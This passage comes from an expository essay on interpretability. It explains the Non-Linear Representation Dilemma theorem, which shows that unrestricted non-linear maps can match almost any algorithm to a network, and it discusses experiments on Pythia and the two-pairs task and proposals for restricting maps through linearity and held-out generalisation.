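Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If we put no limits on the translation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of almost any network that performs the task. Their theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
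2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always put it into different states.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one place to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for current models, though not always true. For example, they prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

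The theorem concerns interventions that copy values from runs on other inputs. In the proof, a single number with unlimited digits can identify an entire input, so the translation can record the whole input in each of its new variables. When we copy one variable from a different input, we get a combination that no ordinary run produces. The translation has to turn this combination back into a state of the network, but nothing determines which state, so we can choose one that produces the output the algorithm would give. The third assumption ensures that suitable states exist, and there are enough of them to give each combination its own.

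The translation in the proof is a look-up table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to produce the output that the translation selects. We therefore learn little from a successful intervention of this kind about how the network gets its answers when nobody intervenes.

Such a translation might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The first used single units unchanged, the second allowed only rotations and similar linear changes, and the third used a reversible neural network to make complicated non-linear changes. They scored each map by how often the network, after an intervention, gave the output the algorithm predicted.

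On the task with two pairs, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network no longer represented in a usable form whether each pair matched. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps even scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

The same problem appeared in Pythia language models, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then picks the other one. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and perfectly to models with random weights, so a map can apparently supply an ability that the model lacks. These models didn't satisfy the fifth assumption, so the experiments found the problem in cases the theorem doesn't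 cover.

Geiger and colleagues reply that the maps were strikingly hard to find. That was true of one algorithm for the two-pairs task, which copies the first object and works out the answer from there. Its scores stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their non-linear maps weren't powerful enough. The other algorithms they tested on that task were much easier to match, so we can't rely on the difficulty of finding a map to rule out bad ones.

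### Restricting the maps

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. This would exclude the translation that made $D_1$ look like a cause, because no weighted sum of $D_1$ and $D_2$ gives the required values of $B_2$. There is also some evidence that linear maps reflect what a model has learned. During the training of the largest Pythia model, the success of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, whereas the most complex maps were nearly perfect from the start.

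But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps on these grounds. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also supply part of the answer. They can miss real structure too. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store a sequence of symbols by marking each symbol's position with the size of a pattern, an encoding that a linear map can't separate. And a method that assumes features are linear can't provide independent evidence that they are.

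Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing maps case by case. Researchers who have reason to think a feature is linear can use linear maps, and others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Nobody has found a principled point at which a map becomes too complex. Researchers had the same trouble with probes, and one of their precautions, testing on an untrained network, also helps here. If a map scores over 80 per cent on an untrained network, a nearly perfect score on the trained one is much weaker evidence than it looks.

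A better restriction is that the map should work on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear maps on names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training, the scores were low, as we would expect if the maps had memorised answers. Geiger and colleagues also think that prediction makes an implementation explanatory. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we can predict that the child will succeed with arrows too. If the child fails with arrows, we should conclude that the child's representation of sameness was more limited than we thought.

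There is a reason for this restriction, but it doesn't give us one line between program and process that suits every purpose. A map may work for new names and fail for new sentence structures, and we have to decide which matters. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits on maps to vary with the kind of system and the kind of task.

An explanation of consistent behaviour should be tested on new inputs from the contexts where the behaviour is consistent. Suppose researchers claim that a model represents the antonym relation in English, French and multiple choice, although its activity looks different in each. If they fit a separate map for each context, they can make almost any three states count as the same feature. They should find one map using English and French, then test it unchanged on multiple choice. If swapping the feature then changes the answer as predicted, the three contexts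 share more than a label. The driving heads that Opiełka and colleagues found would be a good test case, because their outputs differ so much between formats.
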